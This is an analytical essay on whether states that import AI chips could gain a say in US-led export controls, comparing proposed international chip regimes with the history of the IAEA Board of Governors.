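# Giving compute-importing states a voice in chip export and allocation decisions

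## Who decides where AI chips go, and who is left out

AI chips are processors for training or running artificial intelligence models, powerful enough that governments restrict their export. Buyers want them for compute, the processing capacity they supply. Most countries cannot make AI chips and depend on the few that can. These importing states have no part in deciding who receives the chips. The United States writes most of the rules that matter, and other governments have no formal right to see a rule before Washington publishes it.

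International bodies for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and finance have dealt with similar kinds of dependence. Some gave dependent states board seats or weighted votes; others offered independent review or treaty promises of access. These arrangements can make controls easier to accept, but they can also slow decisions, spread secrets and reduce suppliers' control. For AI chips, there are so far only national laws and bilateral talks, though several authors have proposed an international regime.

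### How a few states can block a sale

A supplier state is one that controls a step in chip production that others cannot readily replace. Several countries control such steps. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips with mostly American software. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading chips and prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with authority over any one of these firms can hold up the finished product, and a buyer it refuses has no comparable seller to turn to. That could change, since China is building its own AI chip industry, as Johnson noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

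American export law also applies well outside American territory, mainly through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Under this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies export controls, claims authority over goods made abroad. The rule sets two conditions. The first is that the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a plant whose key equipment is itself such a product. The second concerns where the chip is going and who will receive it. If a sale meets both conditions, the seller may need an export licence, a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country, much as if the chip were being shipped from the United States. BIS expanded the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

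*Rationed Intelligence* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay by the law student Shivam Kumar, gives the example of a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American design tools and machines. The US government claims the right to block its sale even if no American company takes part. A seller that ignores the claim risks being put on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. Kumar argues that, whatever firms think of the legal claim, they comply because losing American suppliers, customers and banks would threaten their survival. The same dependence limits the other supplier states. The Netherlands, for example, does not have final control over exports of ASML's machines, because they contain American components.

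### Tiers, caps and licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, targeting China, and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the 2023 controls, the licence requirement depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination, and this is still the case. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore counts as Chinese, and Malaysia has no say in that decision.

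In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted every country in the world into three tiers:

- Tier 1 held the United States and eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They could receive controlled chips without a licence.
- Tier 3 held the states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which BIS would presume denial.
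- Tier 2 held everybody else. For most of these countries the rule set a national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents over the years 2025 to 2027. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

A Tier 2 government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls with American security standards. This gave importing states something to bargain for, but they could negotiate only over their own conduct, not over the tiers, the size of the cap or the criteria for moving up.

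The caps never came into operation. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and comments were due the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Governments without a vote therefore had some influence, but they could not decide what came next, and for eighteen months companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still held.

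Meanwhile, policy towards China loosened for some chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips. Applicants had to accept volume limits tied to US sales, independent testing of the chips and checks on customers. Within a week the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of the newer Blackwell class to China for two years and give Congress a say over individual licences. The parties to this dispute over who should share in the decision were all in Washington.

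The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, a type of US regulation that is binding before the public is invited to comment. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights (the trained numerical values that make up an AI model), and keeps the worldwide scope of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted elsewhere.

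Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement in all five countries, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor nearby needs one. Importing states may still host a good deal of compute under this arrangement, but foreign companies will probably own more of it.

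A separate part of the rule deals with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad and never takes possession of a chip. Sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules. One H100 scores about 15,840, so the sum is

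12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758,

or roughly 760 H100-equivalents. That is about 95 of the eight-chip servers in which H100s commonly ship, a small installation by current standards. It is also about 1.5 per cent of the old national cap, although the two numbers limit different things: the cap applied to everything a country bought, and the new threshold applies to what a data centre provides to one group of customers. Operators cannot escape it by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds up "linked" data centres that share resources. Nor does it matter who first bought the chips. An operator that later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence at that point.

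Even the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that usually writes such rules, did not write this one. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign ministry that had spent years building relationships with BIS officials may have been talking to the wrong office.

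The rule came out just as President Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings and left open the possibility that he would trade the rule away. He did not, and American officials were still defending it in December. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the summit of 19 November produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

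### How the five governments responded

Singapore answered in the most detail. On 17 November, two ministries said they were studying the measure and discussing "trusted access" for Singapore companies with the US authorities. The same day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate US checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Wong added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against firms that used the country to get around them.

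The offer had a precedent in June 2025, when BIS carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

Wong also pointed out that most of the chips in Singapore's sales figures never enter the country. According to figures from 2025, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Anyone giving importing states a say in proportion to their imports would have to choose which of these figures to use.

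The other governments said less. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres because it did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the text and asking industry how the rule would affect investment. Malaysia's trade ministry had announced on 13 November, before the rule, that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had since left, and whether they had left lawfully. Brazil, the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, seems to have made no public statement. In the reported responses, no government disputed Washington's authority to make the rule. They may accept that authority, or they may be cautious because their companies will soon be applying for licences.

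Importing states have one formal channel, the public comment period, which is also open to any company or private citizen. It runs for sixty days, to 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect, so the licence requirement will have been in force for two months when the comment period closes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have ninety days from the effective date to obtain a licence, so their deadline falls about four weeks after comments close.

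A government that fears diversion has good reason not to announce a restriction months in advance, because traders would use the interval to ship as much as they could. But that argument applies better to the first weeks of a rule than to the choice of countries, and it does not explain why Brazil should have to make its case through the same process as everybody else. Kumar makes a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule in a Völkerrechtsblog essay, arguing that foreign governments could not use the open comment period to contest the basic premises of the classification. The rule was withdrawn after foreign protests, which weakens his complaint somewhat. However, industry and close allies also protested, and nobody can tell how much the objections of Tier 2 governments would have achieved alone.

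Singapore also had an informal channel. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, on 17 November, the day after the announcement. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres".

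### What a voice could cover, and how strong it could be

"A say in chip exports" could mean many things, because the American rules combine quite different kinds of decisions. This section separates them by what each one settles.

| Kind of decision | What it settles | Recent American example |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Which items need a licence, and above what performance | Removal of model weights from the control list, November 2026 |
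| How countries are classified | Which rules apply to which destinations and owners | The three tiers of 2025; the five countries of 2026 |
| How much each may receive | Quotas or caps over a period | The cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents |
| Individual licences | Whether one shipment may go to one buyer | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| Emergency or enforcement action | Quick steps against suspected diversion or breach | The on-site check at Megaspeed; additions to the Entity List |

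The kinds of decision differ in pace and in how much secret information they involve. The texts of chip rules are public, and BIS has issued at least six major ones since October 2022, a pace that would leave time to consult other governments on a control list. Licence files contain a buyer's commercial plans and sometimes intelligence about the buyer, and enforcement often depends on surprise.

Importing states' interests also vary with the kind of decision. They mostly agree in wanting narrower control lists. Under a quota with a fixed total, they compete, since more chips for Indonesia means fewer for Brazil. Classification puts them in partial competition, because a state gains from moving up a class and gains slightly more if its neighbour does not.

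A voice also comes in degrees:

- Being informed: the supplier tells the importing state what it has decided, preferably with reasons and before the decision takes effect. Even this is not assured at present. On 27 November Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had halted server shipments to the country.
- Being consulted: the importing state can comment while the decision is still open, and the supplier remains free to disregard the comment. A comment period that begins once a rule is in force is a weak version of this.
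- Voting: the importing state's preference counts towards the result, though others can outvote it.
- Blocking: the importing state can stop a decision, alone or with a few others.
- Appealing: once a decision exists, the importing state can take it to somebody other than the original decision-maker, who has power to reverse it or send it back.

Voting and blocking give a state more power than consultation does. A right of appeal is separate, because a state might have one without having a vote, or might be outvoted and have no way to appeal. Under current American practice, importing governments have neither a vote nor a right of appeal. The seller applies for the licence, so the government of the buyer's country is not a party to the case.

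The effect of a veto would depend on whether it applied to new export controls or to releases of chips. A veto over new controls would protect importing states from sudden exclusion, but it would also let one uncooperative member freeze the control list, as Russia has done since 2022 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. A veto over releases would let any member deny chips to a rival. Importing states would therefore have reason to want the first veto and to fear other states holding the second.

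By this measure, Helberg has offered to consult Singapore about what makes a data centre trustworthy, which is relevant to individual licences and perhaps later to classification. That is more than the other four governments have publicly received. Helberg, a State Department official, made the offer after the rule was in force, and it gives Singapore no right to an answer.

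## What proposed chip regimes offer importing states

Researchers have drafted several international regimes for AI chips, and the US government has begun to organise its partners into a looser grouping. Most of these designs offer importing states chips or other benefits of AI if they accept certain rules, but few would let them help write those rules.

### Chips for states that comply

The most common offer is access to chips in exchange for compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models this offer on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for the most advanced AI systems, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Parties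 to a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, could not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not met the agency's standards. A state that failed to meet them could qualify later by complying.

Governments in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule could not negotiate over the criteria for moving up. Belfield's scheme would appeal to importing states because they would know what they had to do to buy chips. An international agency would help judge whether they had done it, so their classification would no longer depend on one supplier.

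It would not depend much on the importers either. The agreement needs only a few active members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency's standards to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes from ten countries and the European Union. Belfield's list of members includes Singapore but not Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand, the other countries singled out in the American rule of November 2026. Belfield borrows the IAEA's tasks but describes no counterpart to the IAEA's 35-member board, on which importing states also sit.

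Belfield concedes that critics could accuse the agreement, as they do the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and had no effective regulation of advanced AI when Belfield wrote, "could chafe". Belfield answers that American export controls already affect the whole world and will probably last, so critics should compare the agreement with those controls, not with free trade. That seems fair with regard to access, but a government that prefers a published test to an American official's discretion can still object that it had no part in writing the test.

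The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), proposes a much stricter bargain. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a treaty. Sales of AI chips between parties to the treaty would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. On paper, joining would be a considerable improvement for Malaysia or Brazil, where most buyers now need a licence.

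In return, states would accept close supervision. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training, would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present on site. Sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a university with a modest cluster, whether in Thailand or the United States, could need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

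The treaty would also make it hard for an importing state to start making its own chips. Chip-making equipment gets no presumption of approval, even between parties. The United States and China would have to agree on each transfer, after weighing the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. They could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The article that gives them this power has no rule for dividing a capped supply, so the presumption of approval might be of little use to a country that richer buyers had outbid.

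### Who would hold the votes

The United States and China have this power because they are the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the system from day to day. Both members must agree before the council can act, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Since the technical body authorises chip transfers, either country could presumably stop a shipment between two others. China could block one to India, for instance. Importing states have most reason to fear this kind of veto, a veto over releases, when other countries hold it.

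The council may hold "deliberative sessions" with other parties that it selects, and may give them sensitive information, but a state whose own imports were under discussion would have no right to attend. The council could also add members, but Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and they leave the choice to bargaining. Even Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, would have no seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles without joining, as it has done with the NPT.

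Importing states might do better under a Global AI Oversight Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes this council as part of a system for pausing dangerous AI training. The council would write the control list, classify buyers and decide how many chips each class could have. National governments would still issue licences, as they do in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Whether importing states would share in the council's decisions depends on whether it meets under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, which the proposal leaves open. All five countries named in the November rule belong to the UN, but none belongs to the G7. The description of the council includes no voting rule, so even a UN version might give them seats without much power.

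Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that producers such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan coordinate production quotas, perhaps through a "Chip Producers Alliance". One of their models is OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, in which oil importers have no vote. Importing states could therefore help decide how chips are divided among buyers without having any say in how many are produced.

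*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) uses the warmest language about importing states. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep the relevant chips and models from non-members. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what the benefits should be, and well represented from the start in shaping the whole package. They might choose subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

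This is a real share in decisions, but mostly in decisions about benefits. O'Keefe also warns against letting a state leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it has received, which pushes the offer towards services the provider can withdraw. On export controls, O'Keefe suggests that the allies whose help the controls need, such as the Netherlands and Japan, may want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". O'Keefe does not settle whether a country that only buys chips would vote on the control list once the regime was running.

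The table sorts the four schemes by the kinds of decision that American chip rules now combine.

| Decision | Secure Chips Agreement | US–China treaty | Global oversight council | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Not settled | Technical body, subject to either power's veto | The council | Members, coordinating their export controls |
| How countries are classified | By compliance with the agency's standards | By treaty: party or non-party | The council | By membership, with expulsion for non-compliance |
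| How much each may receive | Not settled | No national quotas; the two powers may cap world production | The council, within limits on production set by producers | Not settled |
| Individual licences | National governments | Technical body | National governments | Probably national governments |
| Emergency action | Not settled | Head of the technical body, for 30 days | Not settled | Not settled |

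None of the proposed regimes listed here guarantees importing states a vote. The oversight council comes closest, but only if it meets under the UN and its members adopt a voting rule that favours importing states.

### Control after the sale

All four proposals consider ways to control chips after they are sold. Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop unless their digital certificate is regularly renewed. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips with a fixed budget of computation. Once a chip had used up its budget, its owner would apply for more to a national regulator or a treaty body, which could refuse if the chip had moved to a forbidden country or if new export controls covered it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues permits, among other verification methods, remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. O'Keefe mentions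 a more speculative tool, hardware that would keep exported chips from being used for certain risky purposes.

These controls are meant to stop smuggling and forbidden training, but the technology is still immature. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version running on the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. If the controls worked, an importing state's data centres would need continuing permission to run, so a say over renewals would matter more than a vote on the original sale.

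Belfield's paper describes "multiparty control", under which a large training run starts only when several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto and presents it as a safeguard against diversion. It could also give an importing state more power. If the country hosting the data centre held one of the keys, it could block a training run on its own territory, but it would still have no influence over whether the chips arrived.

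### The case for a small council

Scher and colleagues say they want so few decision-makers because an agreement can respond faster and more flexibly when fewer parties are needed to change it. They have some reason to worry about speed. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models that would have needed nine times the permitted computation when the limit was set. The treaty's restrictions on research should slow this trend, but if a council took years to agree on changes, its limits could still become outdated.

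Their second reason is power. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and the council's membership reflects that. Belfield reasons similarly about a separate idea, a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, listing joint decision-making among the disadvantages for Washington. The allies' best argument for inclusion is that they have things the project needs, including chip factories, skilled people and cheap electricity.

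Importing states have responded mainly with complaints about particular rules. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to the premise of their Tier 2 status, that they had to stay at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. O'Keefe acknowledges a broader grievance among some in the Global South, who feel that benefit-sharing under earlier regimes, such as the IAEA's, has fallen short of its promises. No importing government or UN body seems to have published a proposal in 2026 for importing states to share in chip export decisions.

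Importing states would have a good argument against terms that can change quickly. A country that has attracted large investments in data centres needs terms that will last for years. If two foreign governments can change them in a few days, investors bear the risk, and the host country probably faces higher costs or gets fewer projects as a result.

The treaty already allows quick action, which also weakens the argument that a council of two is needed for speed. The head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the council then has thirty days to confirm the change. A council of fifteen could meet in that time, but it might well fail to agree, because the treaty requires consensus and any added member could let an urgent measure lapse. The case for a council of two therefore rests largely on the objection to giving more states a veto. Majority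 voting would weaken that case, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept a rule that lets others outvote them.

### What governments have built

The US government has built a coalition for AI supply chains called Pax Silica, led by Jacob Helberg of the State Department. It covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The coalition had 24 members by late June 2026, according to *AI security* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS published by Prokerala. Ten countries had joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*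 (2026) that it had signed on behalf of the EU.

Countries seem to join the American grouping by having something to contribute. The Atlantic Council lists the early members' contributions as chip manufacturing from Japan and South Korea, minerals from Australia, engineers from India, and energy and capital from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. At least three members have pledged money through their sovereign wealth funds. So the Emirates, which Belfield had expected to resent chip controls, was able to join within two years. A poor country that needs compute but has no scarce resource to offer would find it harder to join.

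The State Department offers signatories a "concierge" service for buying American AI products, but the influence they gain from membership is less clear. Helberg called the group "very flexible" and "a two-way street", and said that members could help shape its priorities, but it has no publicly known voting rule. Some observers have described it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The State Department has always presented it as an initiative more about AI than about chips.

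In November 2026 a smaller group of ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, in the words of the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

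The working groups could eventually give importing members a regular place to comment on controls before Washington adopts them. Singapore's experience suggests that they do not have one yet. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the declaration, which was reported on 16 November. The same day, the US government announced its new chip rule, with Singapore among the five countries on its licensing list. Singapore's ministries were still studying the rule the next day. The country seems to have had little warning and no power to keep itself off the list.

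China, which is outside the group, objects to it altogether. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. China has a stake in this complaint because it is the main target of American controls, but countries that want to join but have little to offer may sympathize somewhat.

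In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht makes the best case for such an arrangement. Leicht argues that shared values have proved a poor guarantee of access to American technology, and that an ally's access is more secure if it supplies something the United States needs, because Washington would lose by breaking the deal. That would give some importing states influence even without a vote.

Leicht also explains why many governments doubt that the terms will last. The United States is trying to develop at home the same capabilities it seeks from its allies, who may lose their access once it succeeds. It also ties technology to other disputes. Leicht cites reports that Washington had stopped delivering on a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated matters. If this can happen to a close ally with a signed agreement, a country that mainly contributes money or electricity has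 reason to want firmer guarantees.

The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program gives importing states even less influence. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which American companies together supply everything a country needs to run AI. Some companies asked the department to let trusted foreign firms join the groups that bid, but non-American firms appear to be ineligible, according to the Atlantic Council. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American system, but the department's guidance the following month did not mention it. An importing government can accept or decline a package, but its own companies may have no part in assembling it.

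A US draft of March 2026 would have given importing governments a more direct role by making very large chip purchases depend on terms agreed between the two governments. When a seller applies to Washington for a licence, the importing government has no place in the negotiation. Under the draft, it could have bargained over security checks or the use of the chips, but only for its own purchases, and the supplier could still have refused. The rule that took effect in November relies on ordinary licences instead.

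## Board seats on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency

On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), countries that buy nuclear technology vote alongside countries that sell it. The agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. Its roughly 180 member states meet once a year in a General Conference, and a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency between meetings.

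### How a state gets a seat

Under Article VI of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, a state can join the board by designation, which is for states with advanced technology, or by election.

1. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes the production of source materials such as uranium.
2. The board then looks at eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten is in an area, the board also designates the most advanced member there. At present this adds three states, for a total of 13.
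3. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, half of them each year. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the remaining two areas in Asia and the Pacific one each. Two more seats "float" between areas.

Designated members serve for one year, but the board can designate them again without limit. Elected members serve for two years, and most cannot run again for the following term.

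In 2025–26 the designated members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States, judging by Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) and the previous year's election results from the IAEA (2024). All ten states that the agency classed as most advanced in 1957 are included, if Russia counts for the Soviet Union. Brazil and Argentina seem to take turns in a designated seat, which would be unlikely under a real ranking of nuclear technology. Argentina had the seat in 1963 and Brazil had it in 1973. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) reported that Brazil won an elected seat instead in September 2026.

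Every board member has one vote, whereas the International Monetary Fund ties votes to financial contributions. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 members vote, an ordinary decision takes 18 votes and a budget takes 24. The 13 designated members could therefore block a budget by voting together, but the 22 elected members could outvote them on almost everything else.

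### The bargain of 1956

Suppliers wanted a formula more favourable to themselves. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations through the agency's archives, beginning with an American draft for a 16-seat board. Five seats were for the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material and five for other leading producers, leaving six for election. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

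Twelve governments met in Washington in 1956 to revise the agency's draft statute. Developing countries objected most to the board seats for producers. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Egypt said that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers, who should have seats "as a right accruing to them". India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

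The compromise was a board of 23. Ten seats went to the most advanced states, either in the world or in their own area. Two went to uranium producers from a list of four (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), one went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the other ten were filled by election. India, which had proposed dividing the world into eight areas, gained a designated seat as the most advanced country in South Asia, and Brazil gained one in the same way. Importing states have good reason to want this area rule in a chip treaty, because it gives seats to countries that could not compete with the leading suppliers.

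African governments did worse. Some delegations believed they had an unwritten agreement that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to any area, but Morocco failed to win that seat in the first election, in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats, but at the same session it again elected no African country. South Africa, then under white minority rule, held the area's designated seat.

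Britain proposed that, as a stopgap, two African states take part in the board's work with every right except a vote. Critics on the board called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it, and Ghana and Tunisia took their places in September 1962. The amendment came into force five months later, and at the next election Congo, Morocco and Iran won the three guaranteed seats, which the earlier informal understanding had failed to secure. Jacob Helberg has assured Singapore that it can shape the standard for trusted data centres, and Singapore might also want that assurance in a binding text.

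### Why the board stopped growing

Elected members gained their majority in 1973, when an amendment raised the board to 34 seats, 22 of them elected. The General Conference had approved it by 54 votes to 9. It also abolished the separate seats for uranium producers. Producing uranium still counted towards being "most advanced" but no longer earned a seat by itself. Several members of Pax Silica joined by offering minerals, money or energy, and the uranium producers' experience suggests that a claim based on such contributions may not last.

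China joined the agency in 1984 and received a designated seat, the board's thirty-fifth. The board recommended the change "unanimously and even without any discussion". By then, developing countries had spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In 1977 African states made up 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but held 15 per cent of the board's seats. Niger called it "absurd" that regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

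By 1987 two proposals for a board of 44 were under discussion. The United States circulated a paper against the idea, arguing that a board of that size would cost more, put more pressure on its chair and make meetings harder to schedule. Members would find it harder to reach consensus and would rely more on bargaining between political blocs. The United States also argued that the board might turn from an executive body into a legislature, at the General Conference's expense. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that more seats would satisfy the under-represented areas, bring in more medium-sized states and make the chair's job easier.

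Nine extra seats would hardly have made meetings impossible to schedule, but the concern about consensus was more serious. So was the possible loss of the "blocking third", the share of votes that can defeat a two-thirds decision, which the American paper seems not to have listed as a concern. Belgium had said two years earlier that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the blocking third. The dispute about efficiency was probably also about who could block a budget.

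In 1999 the General Conference finally approved an amendment providing for a board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. It is still not in force, because two thirds of the member states must accept it. As the membership has grown, the number needed has risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when only 68 had accepted. Since 2017 about one state a year has accepted it. At that pace the remaining 52 acceptances would take until about 2077, even if no new members joined.

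The amendment also requires the General Conference to confirm, by a 90 per cent majority, a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas. No official list exists, mainly because Arab governments have refused to have Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group. A state without an area cannot stand for election to the board, and 17 states were in that position in 2023.

Kazakhstan had no area for three decades, even though it had agreed to host a reserve of reactor fuel owned by the IAEA (Arms Control Association, 2015). In September 2025 it nominated itself for a Far East seat that the Philippines was expecting. After hurried talks on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected by November. The Philippines won the seat (IAEA, 2025), and Kazakhstan later joined the group. Twelve states still have no area.

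Mayhew concludes that, with some exceptions, developing countries have pushed for a larger and more open board while developed countries have resisted or delayed. Those who want change also disagree, as most states not assigned to an area want the 1999 amendment to take effect, while Iran wants a complete redesign. The board has grown from 23 seats for 60 members in 1957 to 35 seats for about 180, so the share of members with a seat has halved, from 38 to 19 per cent.

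A chip treaty could avoid some of this by letting its board grow automatically with the membership, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982. Its drafters would have to include the rule from the start, since suppliers would have little reason to accept it later.

### The agency as a distributor of nuclear material

The board's founders expected it to decide who received nuclear material. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower had proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would share it out for peaceful uses. Articles IX and XI of the Statute turned this into a procedure, which is the closest precedent for an international body that allocates chips:

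- A supplier tells the agency how much material it will make available. It may offer as much or as little as it likes.
- A state that wants material submits a project. The board considers whether the project is useful and safe, whether the state has the money and staff to carry it out, and whether it could obtain the material elsewhere. The board must also consider fair distribution and "the special needs of the under-developed areas of the world".
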